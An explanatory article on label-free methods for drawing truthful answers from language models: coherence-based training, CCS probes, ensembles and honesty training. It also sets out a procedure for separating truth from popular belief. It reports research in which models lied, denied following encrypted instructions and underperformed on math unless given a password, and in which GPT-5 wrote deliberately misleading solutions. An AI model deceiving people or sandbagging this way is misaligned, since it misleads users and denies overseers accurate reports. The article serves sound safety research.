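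The most coherent list of answers need not contain the most likely answer to each question. One example in the paper is a model that predicts which sauces a person uses. The model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on the burger, at 35%, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair. Choosing the most coherent list can help if the individual answers are unreliable and the pattern is right, but it can also favour a set of false beliefs that fit together.

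The theory connects coherence with accuracy through a limit on how misleading a test can be. If a developer has checked N randomly chosen answers, the gap between the accuracy on those answers and the accuracy on all of them is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)]

With 1,000 checked answers and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 13 percentage points for a list that takes 15 bits and 39 points for one that takes 150. The limit holds for every list at once, so it applies even if the developer chose a list because it matched the checked answers.

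So the guarantee depends on answers that someone has checked. Label-free methods have no such answers, but the paper argues that the model absorbed its supervision in pre-training. A further theorem shows that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the starting model used to measure coherence has probabilities as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. The paper considers a pretrained model the best available approximation of that process. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but a pretrained model approximates what people write, which differs from the truth where misconceptions are common. The paper also warns that its theorem concerns only a worst-case minimum. Its argument that coherence alone can replace checked answers is a conjecture.

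One objection is that such a search might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. In response, the paper argues that most false belief systems contradict the pre-training text and therefore score badly, and that models with stronger reasoning will detect more contradictions. But it leaves open whether this is enough to single out one set of answers. This argument is weakest for falsehoods that the pre-training text repeats.

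In one of its experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The misleading solutions received higher probabilities when scored one at a time. But the honest ones rose more in probability when scored alongside the other solutions in their group, so comparing solutions revealed a sign of honesty that scoring them separately had missed. The deception was artificial, and natural mistakes may not show the same pattern.

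In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems to make them more coherent. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, though picking the best of 40 noisy results exaggerates the difference. The paper recommends stopping early or using fewer questions, but choosing the stopping point or the number of questions requires some way to measure accuracy.

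### The conditions for success

Together, the experiments and the theory suggest five conditions for such training to help. A developer can test all of them on a small sample of questions with known answers.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the information | Training makes it more confident in its guesses | See whether a probe or prompt with correct labels does well |
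| Truth is the most prominent feature that fits the objective | The labels follow politics, popular belief or style | Add a distraction and see whether the verdicts change |
| The model's mistakes are not shared across answers and questions | Training reinforces the common mistake | Measure accuracy on known misconceptions |
| The questions have answers | The model gives confident verdicts on matters of opinion | Include some unanswerable questions and compare confidence |
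| Training stops before collapse | Outputs become uniform or wrong while the training score stays high | Measure accuracy at regular intervals |

A model that judges its own answers must also be better at recognising a false answer than at avoiding one, and CCS needs a reasonable mix of true and false statements. The task description must indicate what the developer wants, because otherwise no method could have guessed that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun.

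School mathematics meets most of these conditions, which helps explain the good results on GSM8K. Political fact-checking may fail to meet several of them, because political leaning can be more prominent than truth and a model's mistakes may also appear in much of its training text.

### Do ensembles and easy examples help?

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, a less prominent feature might be right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading directions found by PCA. One of their two weighting methods, consensus weighting, kept a probe's answers if they agreed with the group's on more than half the examples and reversed them otherwise. This works much like a vote, so a distraction that affects most of the probes will also affect the result.

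The other way uses a little outside information. The researchers tested each probe on the easy number comparisons and gave more weight to those that did well. If one probe ranked a true comparison above a false one 80% of the time and another did so 60% of the time, the better probe received e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. They also trained single probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and labelled easy examples. They hoped the unlabelled data would reveal which features matter in the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out the irrelevant ones.

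These methods helped only sometimes. The PCA ensembles avoided the political distraction on LIAR but still confused toxic comments with sexually explicit ones. Cluster normalisation had worked well for CCS when Laurito and colleagues tested it with Alice's opinion as the distraction, but it made little difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

Easy labelled examples seem the better choice, because they also determine which group to call true. However, Shrivastava and colleagues remark that training only on easy data doesn't work that well in practice if the hard task differs enough from the easy one. The probe's score of 67% on command sequences with the smaller Llama is an example. A developer could reduce the difference by labelling the easiest questions from the target subject instead of using number comparisons.

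### How does honesty training compare?

Another option is to train a model to be honest in situations that people can check and hope the honesty carries over to situations they can't. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025 on Claude models that lied in five situations. In one, the model followed encrypted instructions but denied knowing about them. In another, it solved math problems properly only if the prompt contained a password.

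The researchers wrote prompts that encouraged deception, such as telling the model to act as a car technician who plays down safety problems. They then trained the model on honest replies, in which it admitted to these instructions or corrected an earlier lie. None of the training data came from the five test situations. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement was not simply due to the models losing the ability to lie.

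This method is close to context distillation. The researchers had a model write the honest replies with an instruction to be honest in its prompt, then left that instruction out during training. People still supplied the instruction and the situations, but nobody had to label the answers to the test questions.

Simple methods also worked best for detecting lies. When the researchers showed a model its own statements and asked whether they were false, it rated a lie as more likely to be false than an honest statement 82% of the time. Honesty training and a suitable prompt raised this to 88%. The researchers stopped pursuing probes after poor early results. But these models had not learned to defend their lies in other conversations, and models that lied more consistently would be harder to catch.

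Honesty training has an important advantage over CCS and ICM because it doesn't require truth to be the most prominent pattern in a set of unlabelled answers. But Wang and colleagues chose situations in which the model appeared to know the right answer, so they tested whether training makes a model more honest, not whether it corrects false beliefs. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same questions, so we don't yet know which works better on questions that people cannot answer.

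### A test that separates truth from popular belief

Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, and popular belief is right about 900 of them. One method reproduces popular belief perfectly, while another identifies the truth with 90% accuracy on every kind of claim.

| Method | 900 claims where popular belief is right | 100 claims where it is wrong | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows popular belief | 100% | 0% | 90% |
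| Follows the truth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two methods have the same overall score, and only the 100 contested claims distinguish them. A method can score 90% overall with any result on the contested claims. For example, it could get all 100 right and miss 100 of the others.

The overall score can rise while a model gets worse at resisting misconceptions. If training raises accuracy on the ordinary claims from 85% to 95% but lowers it on the contested ones from 40% to 20%, the overall score rises from 80.5% to 87.5%.

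A developer could use the following procedure:

1. Collect claims on the subject where the model will be used, with answers from a trustworthy source.
2. Find out separately what people believe about each claim, for instance with a survey, and include plenty of claims that most people get wrong.
3. Set aside a final test set. Do not use it to choose the prompt, the layer, the group to call true or the point at which to stop training.
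4. Measure accuracy on the ordinary and contested claims separately, before and after training.
5. Add a misleading opinion to some of the prompts, chosen at random, and count how many verdicts change.
6. Repeat the training with different proportions of true and false claims, and include some questions that have no answer.
7. Compare the results with simpler methods, such as the model's ordinary answers, examples with random labels and a probe trained on easy questions.

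The number of contested claims matters more than the total. A random sample of 50 from the 1,000 claims would contain about five contested ones, so a single answer would change the score on those by 20 points. With all 100 contested claims, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

A developer should check some of the model's confident answers, chosen at random, as well as the ones it is unsure about. Checking only the unsure answers can save effort, and Mahbub and colleagues found that a few labels on such questions greatly improved predictions of Nigerian opinion. But *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that checking only these answers fails if a model has learned a misleading feature, because its confidence will depend on that feature too. For example, a probe that has learned political leaning may be most confident about strongly partisan claims, whether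 they are true or false.

The test cannot rule out a human simulator that copies well-informed people. Repeating it with claims that most educated people get wrong but specialists get right partly solves this problem. If a model's accuracy falls steadily as the claims move beyond what most people know, the model is probably following human opinion, though the claims may also be getting harder for it to judge.

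### Why failures stay silent

In ordinary supervised training, a developer notices a failure because the model's answers disagree with the labels. Without labels, the developer has only the method's own measurements, which can look normal when the method has learned the wrong thing. On LIAR, a developer without the factual labels could have asked about factual correctness and seen confident verdicts. The developer could not have told from the verdicts alone that they followed political leaning.

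Some warning signs can be checked without labels, such as contradictions or verdicts that change with a professor's opinion, but a consistent misconception may produce neither. The full test requires questions with known answers, and for those a developer could have used labels instead. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Good results on GSM8K are weak evidence of success on such a task, and a failure might stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

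Rare events make this worse. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 command sequences are malicious, and a detector flags 50 sequences, including 5 of the malicious ones. A developer who inspected every flagged sequence would find the 45 false alarms but none of the 15 missed attacks. Those attacks are among the 9,950 unflagged sequences, and checking 200 of these at random would give only a 26% chance of finding at least one. Even that figure holds only if the developer would recognise an attack on sight, which may not be true in the cases where people most want a label-free detector.
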